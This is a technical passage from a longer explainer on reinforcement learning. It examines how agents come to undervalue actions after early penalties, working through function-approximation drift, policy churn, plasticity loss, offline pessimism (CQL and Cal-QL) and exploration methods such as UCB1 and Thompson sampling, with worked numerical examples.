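In both versions, learning that A gives 0 raises the estimate for B from −0.50 to −0.32, because it undoes the part of the penalty that went into the first weight. The rest of the penalty is in the second weight, which A doesn't use, so repeating A can't remove it.

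When A improves, the estimate for B rises in one version and falls in the other. With an overlap of 0.6, B's estimate ends up above its true value of 0.2, although the agent has learned nothing new about B. The agent still doesn't take B, because A's estimate has risen further. If all feature lists have the same length, as they do here, an update after A never changes B's estimate more than A's. B's estimate can therefore get closer to A's only when A's rewards are lower than expected.

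If A starts to give −1 instead, a positive overlap delays the agent's return to B because both estimates fall together. The agent returns to B once the estimate for A drops below −0.8, compared with −0.5 for a table and −0.2 for a negative overlap. Updates after a third action, or in other states, can also change which of A and B has the higher estimate.

### How a penalty spreads

The same formula applies when the agent trains on B. With an overlap of 0.6, the penalty for B lowered the estimate for A to −0.30, although A had never given a negative reward. An untried action with the features (0.8, 0.6), very similar to B's, would fall to −0.48. If that action is good, the agent undervalues it without having had any bad luck with it.

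Penalties can spread between states in the same way. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a small policy network that has one working feature left and chooses between two actions in two states. Making an action more likely in one state also makes it more likely in the other if the feature has the same sign in both, and less likely if the signs differ. A penalty would have the reverse effects. PPO's clipping doesn't prevent this, because it only stops a state's own samples from pushing a probability past the limit.

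### Can churn bring an abandoned action back?

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often an update changes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. They studied two agents that play Atari games, DoubleDQN and R2D2, both descended from the deep Q-network (DQN), which applies Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. Across 15 games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. An agent like DQN makes about 10 million updates in a full run, so its greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

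This surprised people in the field. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. Much of the change also doesn't improve the agent. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's performance had leveled off.

To find out whether churn helps agents explore, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN in four ways, with three random seeds per game:

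- The standard agent made a random move 1% of the time.
- The second version made no random moves after the first 2% of training.
- The third version kept the random moves but chose its other moves with an older copy of its network. It refreshed this copy only every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates, which removed most of the churn from its behavior.
- The fourth version had neither random moves nor frequent churn.

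The second version performed well in many games, so churn can provide enough exploration by itself. The third sometimes did worse than the standard agent despite its random moves. The fourth collapsed in most games.

A greedy agent with a network can therefore escape from situations in which a greedy agent with a table would stay stuck. But the experiment measured game scores, not whether agents returned to actions they had wrongly penalized. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favor actions whose estimates are already close to the highest. Suppose side effects make the difference between two estimates normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. An action that is lower by 0.1 on average would have the higher estimate 16% of the time, but an action that is lower by 0.5 would have it only once in 3.5 million times. Consistent with this, a training method that deliberately widens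 the gaps between estimates greatly reduced churn. Churn therefore probably helps a severely penalized action much less than one that is only slightly behind.

To find the cause of the churn, the researchers changed one part of training at a time. Churn stayed high when they held the data fixed and when they replaced Q-learning's targets with observed returns. It dropped sharply when they froze every layer except the last, so that the network could learn only a linear function of fixed features. They concluded that churn comes from noisy updates to a deep network in which every update can affect all states and actions.

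Tang and Berseth treat churn mainly as a problem, because a change in the estimates alters the policy, which changes the next update, and these errors can build up. Their method, CHAIN, penalizes changes in the network's outputs on a separate batch of data. They report that it reduced churn and improved learning in several sets of games and simulated robot tasks. This need not contradict the Atari result, because Schaul and colleagues found that an agent gets most of the exploration benefit even if it refreshes the network that chooses its moves only about once every 1,000 updates. DQN therefore has far more churn than it needs for exploration.

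### When the agent forgets a deserved penalty

Drift can also raise an estimate that was correctly low. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes agents that learn to avoid a catastrophe, forget about it because they no longer experience it, and then repeat it. Once a DQN avoids the catastrophe, examples of it become a tiny share of the training data or drop out of the replay buffer (the store of past experience). Later updates change the network's estimates for the dangerous states, with few or no examples of the catastrophe to keep them low.

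Adventure Seeker is a simple game designed to show this. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it is higher further right, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN quickly learned a good policy and avoided the edge. With further training, it ended up always moving right and fell off again.

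Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. On the safe part of the hill, moving right leads to higher rewards, and a network that generalizes from those states will also raise its estimate for moving right near the edge. A DQN likewise settled at a constant rate of catastrophes in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart.

*Trial without Error* (2017) found similar behavior in A3C, an on-policy method with a critic, playing Pong. The trained agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once every 100 episodes. The rate fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which suggests that continued updates were responsible. A softmax policy never rules out an action completely, but chance doesn't seem to explain the attempts, because the rate didn't fall when the researchers made the agent always choose its most likely action.

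To remedy this, Lipton and colleagues add a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent subtracts λF(s′) from its Q-learning target, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Half of the fear model's training examples come from a permanent store of dangerous states, which keeps it from forgetting them. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 episodes. Replaying catastrophic states more often to an ordinary DQN didn't help.

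A permanent store would preserve undeserved penalties as well as deserved ones. The paper proves that the fear model lowers average reward by at most λε, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is the probability that the best policy visits a danger state. If the labels are right, ε is close to zero. If a mistaken label covers states where the best policy spends half its time, a λ of 0.5 allows a loss of up to 0.25 per step.

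### How accurate are estimates for untried actions?

A network gives every action an estimate, including actions the agent has never tried in a given state. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate such estimates are. They trained TD3, an off-policy method with a critic, to make a simulated dog walk, and set aside 5% of its experience as a validation set. At regular intervals they reset the simulator to the states in this set, let the current policy choose an action and simulated the outcome.

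The critic's error was larger on the validation set than on its training data, and larger still for the current policy's actions. The estimates were also too high, and increasingly so when the agent made 8 or 16 updates per step instead of one. These errors spread to actions the agent has tried, because the target for a stored transition includes the estimate for the action the current policy would take in the next state, which the agent may never have tried there. Voelcker and colleagues show that, with fixed features, data from the current policy guarantee stable learning, while data from other policies can make the estimates diverge.

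Their remedy replaces 5% of each training batch with transitions from a learned model of the environment. Each transition starts from a stored state and takes the action the current policy would choose there. This closed the gap between errors on the policy's own actions and errors on the validation set, and removed the early overestimation. When the model used random actions instead, performance fell almost to the level without model data. So the benefit came from data on the actions the policy would choose, not just from more data.

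Estimates for penalized actions need not be wrong in the same direction. The policy favors actions with high estimates, so it tends to choose those that the critic overestimates. It avoids actions that the critic underestimates, so this test would rarely include them. The experiment shows that estimates for untried actions can be badly wrong, but not that estimates for avoided actions drift upward.

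### When early experience counts too much

A network can also fail to correct a low estimate when the agent already has the data to do so. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. One cause is replay, which gives early transitions more chances to be drawn. If an agent draws one stored transition at random at each step of a million-step run, it will draw the transition from step 100 about nine times on average and the one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

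In an extreme test, the researchers let an agent collect 100 transitions in a task where a four-legged robot has to run, then trained it on those transitions for 100,000 updates before resuming normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

A second experiment tested whether the problem lay in the data or the network. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly on the same task. The researchers gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same settings but fresh weights, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. In another task, a failing agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but couldn't learn from those successes. An action can therefore stay undervalued even after the agent has tried it again, succeeded and stored the result.

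Nikishin and colleagues propose resetting the network's last layers, or the whole network, at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. Resets raised typical scores by 26% for one method on Atari games and by 31% and 34% for two methods on simulated robot tasks. A reset helps correct a low estimate only if the stored experience contains evidence against it. If the agent's only experience of B is a single reward of −1, the reset network will learn the same low estimate again.

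*MAD-TD* challenges this explanation. Voelcker and colleagues found that resets barely improved their agent. They saw no evidence of primacy bias in their tasks, although they don't rule it out elsewhere. They think wrong estimates for untried actions cause much of the trouble. This could also explain why the new agent did so well with the failing agent's data. Estimates go wrong most easily when an agent has little data, and the new agent had a wide range of experience from its first update.

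Later research has mostly studied loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have shifted their attention from overfitting to measurable causes, such as unresponsive units, growing weights and overly similar features. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that only a tiny fraction of the units in DQN-type networks remained active in changing environments. A different activation function reduced the loss of plasticity but didn't stop new learning from overwriting old knowledge. The two problems are therefore separate, and the same agent could both forget a deserved penalty and be unable to unlearn an undeserved one.

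On-policy agents also lose plasticity. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found this loss throughout their experiments with changing tasks, and several remedies from other settings failed. In some of Moalla and colleagues' PPO agents, the policy network eventually stopped distinguishing between states and chose among actions almost uniformly in all of them. Such an agent once again often takes the actions it had abandoned, but it can no longer learn from the results.

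The cause of plasticity loss is still in dispute. *AltNet* (2025) calls it unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to identify two causal mechanisms. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, link plasticity in PPO to the standard deviation of the policy's actions. If they are right, the amount of exploration affects both which data an agent collects and how well it can learn from them.

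### What decides the direction of drift?

A single update raises the estimate for B if the other action did better than expected and the overlap is positive, or if it did worse than expected and the overlap is negative. Otherwise, it lowers the estimate. Over many updates, these effects partly cancel unless the errors or the overlaps follow a pattern. Adventure Seeker has such a pattern, because the rewards on the safe part of the hill keep pushing up the estimate for moving right.

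The hot stove effect also applies to drifting estimates, because a greedy agent that has abandoned action B tries B again only when drift lifts its estimate for B above its estimate for A. Once the learning rate reaches zero, the estimates stop drifting, and a low estimate is as fixed as it would be in a table.

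## What does offline pessimism do to actions that are rare in the data?

An agent whose estimates drift may eventually try B again, but an agent in offline reinforcement learning can't, because it learns only from a fixed dataset that another policy, the behavior policy, collected beforehand. Researchers use offline learning when experiments are expensive or dangerous, for example to learn about treatments from hospital records.

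An estimate that is too high then lasts as long as one that is too low, so the asymmetry behind the hot stove effect disappears. But overestimates do more damage, because the agent acts on them. Action C from the earlier example gives +1 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise. If the dataset contains a single try of C, there is a 40% chance that it gave +1. After that +1, a greedy online agent would give up on C after about ten more tries. An offline agent would choose C for as long as the agent is in use, and would lose 0.2 per step compared with A.

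### Why untried actions look too good

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* why overestimates are common even without lucky rewards. Q-learning's targets tend to be too high because they use the highest estimate in the next state. Offline, that estimate can belong to an action that doesn't appear in the dataset, so the agent can never compare it with a reward.

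Suppose the next state offers ten actions, all worth 0, and the dataset contains only one of them. If the estimates for the other nine are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest is about 1.5 on average. With γ = 0.9, the target for the preceding action is then about 1.3 too high. An online agent would try the overestimated action and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't, so the error remains and spreads to earlier states.

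In a neural network, higher targets can also raise the estimates for untried actions, which raises the targets again. A standard precaution is to train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues found that this method still overestimated the policy's value by 26 trillion with two networks and by 885,000 with twenty.

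Offline pessimism, the usual remedy for overestimated values, deliberately lowers value estimates where the dataset holds little evidence. The agent then prefers actions with good results in the data over actions that might be good. This protects it from bad actions it would otherwise overvalue, but it can also make it reject good actions that are rare in the data.

### Punished or merely rare?

An offline agent can give B a low value for two reasons, which two datasets can separate. B makes up 1% of both.

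In the first dataset, a greedy agent took B once, received −1 and then took A for the remaining 99 steps. B's average reward is −1, which is 1.2 below its true value of 0.2. In the second, a policy that took B at random 1% of the time ran for a million steps, so it took B about 10,000 times and B's average reward is very close to 0.2.

Any method that fits the first dataset will undervalue B, because the only try was unlucky. The second dataset contains no such error. A pessimistic method may lower the estimate for B in both, because B is rare in both. In the first dataset, this would add to the undervaluation caused by the unlucky reward. An agent produces this kind of dataset when it stops trying an action after a penalty.

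Different steps undo the two reductions. Retraining the agent on the same data without pessimism removes the reduction for rarity, but the estimate of B's value from the first dataset is still −1. Only more tries of B, by this agent or another, can correct that estimate.

### Subtracting an uncertainty term

Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from every estimate. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, credits Jin, Yang and Wang, among others, with developing pessimistic methods of this kind. In a discounted problem, the calculation is

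Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − b(s, a)

V(s) = the highest Q(s, a) in state s

Here r̂ is the average reward in the dataset and P̂ is the observed frequency of each next state. The penalty b is set large enough that it very probably exceeds the combined error in the other two terms. The penalty typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the dataset. The agent repeats the calculation until the values settle. Because V(s′) already includes penalties, they add up along any route through poorly known states.

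In a bandit with rewards between −1 and 1, a standard inequality gives b = 2.7/√n for 95% confidence. In the first dataset, B's estimate is then −1 − 2.7 = −3.7, though in practice the method would cut it off at −1, the lowest value an action can have. In the second dataset, B's estimate is 0.2 − 0.027, or about 0.17, and A's is about −0.003, so the agent correctly chooses B. If A's value is known precisely, B needs only about 185 tries with an average reward of 0.2 to get the higher estimate.

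If every action's average is within its penalty of its true value, an agent using this method loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however badly the data cover the others. The chosen action's true value is at least as high as its lowered estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the best action's lowered estimate, because the agent chose the highest. The best action's lowered estimate, in turn, is below its true value by at most twice its penalty.

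Pessimism protects the agent from actions like C that got high early rewards by luck, but its guarantee is weakest when the best action is rare in the data. After a single try of B, the guarantee limits the loss to 2b, which is 5.4, but the largest possible loss in this bandit is 2, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any outcome.

Counting how often each action was tried in each state works when there are few states and actions. When the states are camera images or joint angles, almost no state occurs twice, so the agent needs another measure of uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues note that methods based on such measures had generally performed poorly offline, because the measures have to be very accurate.

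### The terms of conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) doesn't need to measure uncertainty. It adds two terms to the usual squared error. For each state in the dataset, it minimizes

α [Σ π(a) Q(a) − Σ π_β(a) Q(a)] + ½ Σ π_β(a) [Q(a) − target(a)]²

where π is the learned policy and π_β(a) is the frequency of action a in the dataset. The parts do the following:

- The first sum is the average estimate for the actions that the learned policy takes. Minimizing it pushes those estimates down.
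- The second sum is the average estimate for the actions in the dataset. It has a minus sign, so it pushes those estimates up.
- The squared error pulls each estimate toward its ordinary target, and pulls harder for actions that are common in the data.
- The weight α sets the strength of the first two terms. (It is not a step size here.)

With a table, the agent can minimize over each estimate separately. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

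α [π(a) − π_β(a)] + π_β(a) [Q(a) − target(a)] = 0

and dividing by π_β(a) gives

Q(a) = target(a) − α [π(a)/π_β(a) − 1]

This agrees with the derivation in the appendix of Kumar and colleagues. The ratio arises because the downward push on an action's value is proportional to how often the policy takes the action, while the resistance to that push is proportional to how often the action appears in the data. If an action never appears, there is no resistance and the formula has no finite solution, so the paper's analysis assumes that every action has some data.

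If B is 1% of the data and the policy takes it 50% of the time, CQL lowers its estimate by α (0.5/0.01 − 1) = 49α. The result depends strongly on the policy:

| Policy's probability of B | Change in B's estimate | Change in A's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −99α | +α |
| 50% | −49α | +0.49α |
| 10% | −9α | +0.09α |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | +0.9α | −0.009α |
| 0% | +α | −0.01α |

Once the policy takes B less often than B appears in the dataset, CQL raises B's estimate instead of lowering it. The increase is at most α, while the reduction can reach 99α.

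Because of this reversal, CQL doesn't guarantee that every single estimate is too low. It guarantees this only for the policy's average, where the reduction is

α Σ [π(a) − π_β(a)]² / π_β(a)

which is never negative. In the example with a probability of 50%, it is about 24α. With several states, the reductions add up in the same way as the penalties in pessimistic value iteration. If the policy differs from the data by this much in every state and γ = 0.9, the policy's estimated value ends up about 240α too low.

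The count n doesn't appear in the formula. One try in a hundred steps and 10,000 tries in a million steps both lead to a reduction of 49α. This is how the two forms of pessimism treat B in the two datasets, with α = 0.1 and a policy that takes B half the time:

| Data on B | Average reward | With uncertainty term | With CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, which gave −1 | −1 | −3.7 | −5.9 |
| 10,000 tries | 0.2 | 0.17 | −4.7 |

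The uncertainty term almost disappears when there is enough data, but CQL's reduction does not. Kumar and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds with a smaller α when there are more data, so a researcher could lower it. At a fixed α, however, an action can get a very low estimate even when its average reward is known accurately, because it makes up a small fraction of the dataset.

### Where the policy settles

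The reversal keeps B from disappearing, but it pulls the policy toward the frequencies in the data rather than toward the better action. Suppose the policy keeps shifting toward whichever action has the higher estimate. It comes to rest when the two estimates are equal, which in the second dataset happens when

probability of B = 0.01 + 0.00198/α

With α = 0.1, both estimates are 0.002. B's estimate is only about 0.2 too low, but the agent takes B about 3% of the time, when taking it every time would be best. In the first dataset, with the same α, the policy stops taking B completely and B's estimate settles at −0.9.

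The main version of CQL in the paper replaces the first sum with ln Σ e^Q(a), which has the same effect as replacing π with a softmax over the current estimates. The two conservative terms then add up to the loss for training a model to imitate the actions in a dataset. If α is very large, this loss dominates, and the estimate for B ends up ln 99 ≈ 4.6 below the one for A, whatever rewards the two actions gave.

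At α = 0.1, this version gives B an estimate of about −1.5 in the second dataset, so a greedy agent would always choose A. It would choose B only if α were below about 0.004 or B made up at least 19% of the data.

### Does the pessimism pay?

Kumar and colleagues compared conservative Q-learning (CQL) with earlier methods on simulated robots, and CQL usually did better. On a walking task whose dataset mixed random and expert behavior, CQL scored 91.1 and the best of five other methods scored 2.7, on a scale where 100 is about expert level. On datasets that came from a single policy, CQL was only slightly better or about equal.

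They also trained agents on a small part of the experience a DQN had collected playing Atari games. With 1% of that experience, CQL scored 14,012 in Q*bert, against 384 for the better of two other methods, and it was also ahead in the other four games. With 10%, it was ahead in only three of the five, which fits the idea that pessimism matters less when data are plentiful.

On three datasets from the hopping robot, CQL underestimated its policy's value by 43, 11 and 7. A version without the second sum lowers every estimate, and it underestimated the value by 151, 23 and 157. Every other method the researchers tested overestimated the value on all three datasets.

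These are averages over the actions the policy takes, so they don't show how low the estimates for avoided actions are. The researchers came closer to measuring this on data from an expert, where they compared the estimates for the expert's own actions with the highest estimate among randomly drawn ones. CQL generally ranked the expert's actions higher. A method called BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data but doesn't lower the estimates, ranked the random ones higher, and its performance eventually deteriorated. CQL's ranking is the intended one, but CQL would treat a good action that the expert never took the same way as a bad one.

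### Why the policy can get worse online

Researchers often train an agent offline first and then let it collect new experience, a step called online fine-tuning. This step should give the agent a chance to correct its estimates of undervalued actions. However, *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that agents trained with CQL often lose what they have learned when fine-tuning begins.

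In one experiment, several agents learned a task in which a simulated robot arm has to pick up an object and place it in a container, with a second object as a distraction. All succeeded about half the time after offline training. During online training, three improved slowly, but CQL got worse and took many steps to return to its starting level before it improved. CQL's offline value estimates had been far below the true returns. They jumped when online data arrived, and performance recovered while the estimates were reaching the true scale.

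The researchers attribute the problem to the difference in scale between the estimates and the true values. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 0.8 but has an estimate of −5, and a worse action is worth 0.1 but has an estimate of −6. Offline, this is harmless because the better action still ranks first. Online, the agent tries the worse action, observes its return and raises its estimate to 0.1. The worse action's estimate is now 5.1 higher than the better action's, so the policy switches to it.

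In a bandit, the agent would usually correct its estimate of the better action first, because it takes that action more often. With a neural network and many states, it can correct its estimates unevenly. Once the policy has switched away from the better action, that action is in the same position as B after a bad draw, even though no penalty was involved.

Recovery is therefore not certain. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's success rate fell from 55% before fine-tuning to 13% after it. Nakamoto and colleagues also compared two datasets from a maze, one containing only runs from a fixed start to a fixed goal and the other covering the maze widely. With the narrow dataset, CQL's estimates were much too low, and its performance dropped when fine-tuning began and didn't recover. This didn't happen with the wide dataset.

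### Calibration

To prevent this, Nakamoto and colleagues require the estimates to be calibrated against a reference policy, usually the behavior policy. Let V_ref(s) be the true value of the reference policy from state s. The estimates are calibrated if, for every state in the dataset,

Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) ≥ V_ref(s)

The learned policy's estimated value should therefore never be lower than the reference policy's true value. A policy worse than the reference then can't overtake the learned one merely because its own estimated value has become accurate.

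Their method, Cal-QL, changes one line of CQL. In the term that pushes estimates down, it replaces Q(s, a) with

max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))

If an estimate is below V_ref, changing it no longer affects this term, so the downward push stops. V_ref is calculated from the returns that followed each state in the dataset.

In the running example, V_ref is the average reward in the dataset. With α = 0.1 and a policy that takes B half the time, this is what happens to B's estimate:

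| Data on B | CQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|
| One try, which gave −1 | −5.9 | −0.9 |
| 10,000 tries | −4.7 | 0.002 |

Cal-QL removes nearly all of the reduction for rarity and almost none of the penalty. In the second dataset, B's estimate is still below A's estimate of about 0.05, because the limit comes from the behavior policy's average reward and that policy rarely took B. The published code also applies the limit only to actions drawn from the learned policy. It still pushes down the randomly drawn actions that CQL includes, so an action that the policy has stopped taking gets little protection.

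To explain why calibration should help, the researchers split the reward that an agent loses in each online episode into two parts:

V* − V^π = (V* − max Q) + (max Q − V^π)

Here V* is the value of the best policy and V^π is the value of the current one. Underestimates enlarge the first part and overestimates enlarge the second, so a good method should limit both. The two parts can also cancel. If every estimate is 5 too low but the ranking is right, the first part is 5, the second is −5, and the agent loses nothing. Low estimates cause harm only when they change what the agent does.

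Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on 11 tasks: four mazes for a four-legged robot, three kitchen tasks, three tasks for a robot hand and the picking task. Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of them, including one tie.

### Should the conservative term stay on?

The same tests included agents trained offline with CQL and then fine-tuned without its conservative term. Scores are out of 100 and averaged over the 11 tasks. Regret is the share of the possible reward that the agent lost during fine-tuning.

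| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, term kept | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, term dropped | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL, term kept | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Dropping the pessimism term often ruined performance. In one kitchen task, the score fell from 71 to 0 without the term, but rose from 71 to 75 with it. This is probably because the agent starts overestimating untried actions again as soon as the term is gone, and has to test them one by one. Both versions reached 98 in the two medium-sized mazes, and both failed at the pen task.

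Keeping the term has a different drawback, which average scores don't reveal. Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 prefers A and trains on its own recent steps with the softmax version of CQL. It takes B on 5% of its steps, so its data soon give an accurate average reward of 0.2 for B. When the estimates for A and B are equal, the softmax gives each action 50%, and CQL lowers the value that B's estimate is trained toward by 9α and raises A's by 0.47α. B can overtake A only if its true lead of 0.2 is larger than these two shifts combined, which requires α below about 0.021.

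With a larger α, the agent never prefers B again, even though it keeps trying B and receiving good rewards. Without the pessimism term, the same agent needs about 100 steps to bring an abandoned B back to a tie, as calculated earlier. Pessimism can therefore make an underestimate permanent even when the agent has all the data it needs. If half of each training batch comes from the old dataset, in which B is 1% of the actions, α has to be below about 0.012 for the agent to prefer B again.

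One compromise is to lower α during fine-tuning. In the picking task, Nakamoto and colleagues lowered it from 5 offline to 0.5 online. Their results favor keeping some pessimism at the start, when the agent has little experience of its own. They didn't test whether agents that kept some pessimism eventually returned to good actions that were rare in the original data.

### Replacing the critic

Another option is to keep the policy from offline training and replace its critic. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train no critic offline. They first train a policy to imitate the dataset. They then add a critic with random weights and train both briefly on the old data, for 10,000 steps in most tasks, before online learning begins.

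The methods they started from have no conservative term, yet critics trained offline with these methods can also estimate values too low. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the datasets consist mostly of failed or mediocre attempts. Their low returns spread back to earlier actions, including actions that a better policy could turn into successes. This is the same problem of early clumsiness described at the start, except that the clumsy attempts in the data are not the agent's own.

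One experiment isolated the effect of starting with a critic trained offline, using a small artificial problem with 16 states, one good ending worth 12 and one bad ending worth −8. The policy that collected the offline data headed for the bad ending 98.5% of the time. One critic trained on these data for 500 updates, while a second kept its random starting weights. Both then made 500 updates on the same batches of online data, most of which came from a nearly optimal policy. The critic that started online training with random weights was closer to the true values throughout.

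The paper concludes that reusing the offline critic "retains considerable bias". The experiment supports this for a case where the researchers deliberately made the old and new data very different. The paper shows the size of the error only as a curve. Also, 500 updates are few, so the old critic might have caught up with more training.

The larger experiments cover 28 robot-arm tasks, four base methods and five random seeds. The clearest gains came in a group of five tasks with three cubes, where the average final success rates were as follows:

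| Base method | Offline critic reused | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| QC | 62% | 70% |
| FQL | 18% | 23% |
| QCFQL-nstep | 73% | 83% |
| QCFQL | 58% | 80% |

On three other tasks, which used demonstrations by human operators, discarding the critic brought no consistent gain. On the hardest task, one method improved from 73% to 82% and another fell from 23% to 12%. Li and colleagues infer that discarding the critic helps most when its estimates fit the new situation badly, and note that nobody can yet predict when they will.

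Agents that start fine-tuning with a new critic can also perform worse at first. In five tasks with drawers, buttons and other objects, QCFQL agents with the old critic started with an average success rate of 84%, compared with 8% for those with a new one. Both groups ended at 100%. Only the first group had used a critic to improve its policy offline, so the groups differed in their policies as well as their critics, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain elsewhere came from the critic alone.

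The paper briefly describes two less drastic methods from 2025. WSRL keeps the old critic but first adjusts it on online data only. OPT trains a second critic on the dataset and a small amount of online experience, then gradually changes each critic's weight in improving the policy.

All three approaches can reduce a bias stored in the critic's weights. But like the network resets described earlier, they can correct an unlucky penalty only if the data contain evidence against it.

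## When are optimism and exploration bonuses enough?

Optimism raises the score of a poorly known action, where offline pessimism lowers it, so an agent that can still act tries the action and collects the evidence it lacks. At first, most forms of optimism don't change the value estimate, only how often the agent takes the action.

### Optimistic starting values

The simplest form of optimism is a high starting estimate. Suppose the greedy agent in the running example begins with a credit of k points for B, as if it had already taken B k times and received +1 each time. It now gives up on B only when penalties outnumber successes by k + 1. The chance that B's reward sum ever falls by one point is 2/3, and this has to happen k + 1 times over, so

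probability of permanent abandonment = (2/3)^(k+1)

The same credit makes the agent slower to give up on C, the action with a true value of −0.2:

| Credit k | Agents that abandon B forever | Average loss on C before giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1 point |
| 3 | 20% | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.2% | 11 points |
| 20 | 0.02% | 21 points |

A hundred compulsory tries left 3.5% of agents without B and lost 20 points on C. A credit of 10 does better on both measures because it lets the agent stop early when an action keeps failing.

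Optimistic starting values never reduce the risk to zero, because they raise the agent's estimates only once. *Exploration and Exploitation* warns that if they are the agent's only form of exploration, a good action in a noisy environment can still get a low value from which it never recovers. A constant step size makes this worse. At α = 0.1, seven penalties in a row push an estimate below 0 from any level up to 1. An agent that keeps taking B will eventually meet such a run, so it is certain to abandon B, however high its estimate started.

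### A bonus that grows with neglect

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed a rule called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") that doesn't run out of credit. The steps are short, as Cesa-Bianchi sets them out in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. The agent takes each action once, and from then on takes the action with the highest score:

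score(a) = average reward of a + √(2 ln t / N(a))

Here t is the current step and N(a) is the number of times the agent has taken a.

Suppose the agent permanently stopped taking B. B's average and N(B) would stay fixed while ln t kept growing, so B's score would rise without limit. A would get all the remaining steps, so its bonus would shrink to zero and its score would settle at its average reward. B's score would eventually overtake A's, and the agent would take B again. The agent therefore never permanently stops taking an action, however unlucky that action's first rewards were.

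Auer and colleagues also bound the cost of all this retrying. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected number of times the agent takes an inferior action in n steps is at most

8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

where Δ is the gap between that action's average reward and the best one's. An inferior action can have the highest score only if its own average is much too high, the best action's average is much too low, or the agent has tried it fewer than 8 ln n / Δ² times. For given numbers of tries, the bonus is large enough that each of the two errors has a probability of at most 1/t⁴ at step t. Summed over all steps, these add only a small constant.

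Rescaling the running example's rewards to between 0 and 1 makes the gap 0.1. The agent then takes A at most about 11,000 times in its first million steps, but this bound is not useful for the first 7,000 steps.

Auer and colleagues compared several rules on seven bandits for 100,000 steps. An ε-greedy agent whose exploration rate fell as 1/n usually did best when they tuned it for each bandit, but badly otherwise. A version of UCB1 that adjusts its bonus to the observed reward variance did about as well in most cases without this tuning, although they could not prove a bound for it.

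### The bonus has to match the penalty

The guarantee assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent uses the formula unchanged and its first try of an action brings a reward of −10, while the rival action is worth 0. The agent retries the penalized action only when

√(2 ln t) > 10

which means ln t > 50, or about step 5 × 10²¹. No agent will ever run that long, so the promise that it retries every action is worthless here.

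If rewards lie between −10 and 1, multiplying the bonus by the range, 11, restores the guarantee. The penalized action's score on step 6 is then −10 + 11√(2 ln 6), or about 10.8. The rival, with four tries, has a score of about 10.4, so the agent retries the penalized action.

A large bonus also makes an agent keep retrying actions that deserve their penalty. If the action gives −10 every time, an agent using the scaled rule still takes it about 33 times in the first million steps and loses about 330 points. An agent usually doesn't know the range of rewards in advance. Before its first −10, it might reasonably assume that rewards stay between −1 and 1.

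Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's true value, draws one value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose A's value is known to be 0 and the agent initially treats every success rate for B as equally likely. After one penalty it still takes B 25% of the time, and after three in a row, 6%. The amount of evidence matters as well as the average. At a 40% success rate, the agent takes B 27% of the time after ten tries but only about 2% after a hundred. This method can also fail when a penalty is much larger than the agent's prior allows for. If the prior assumes values and noise of about 1, an agent that receives −10 would retry the action less than once in a trillion steps.

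### When the action is several steps away

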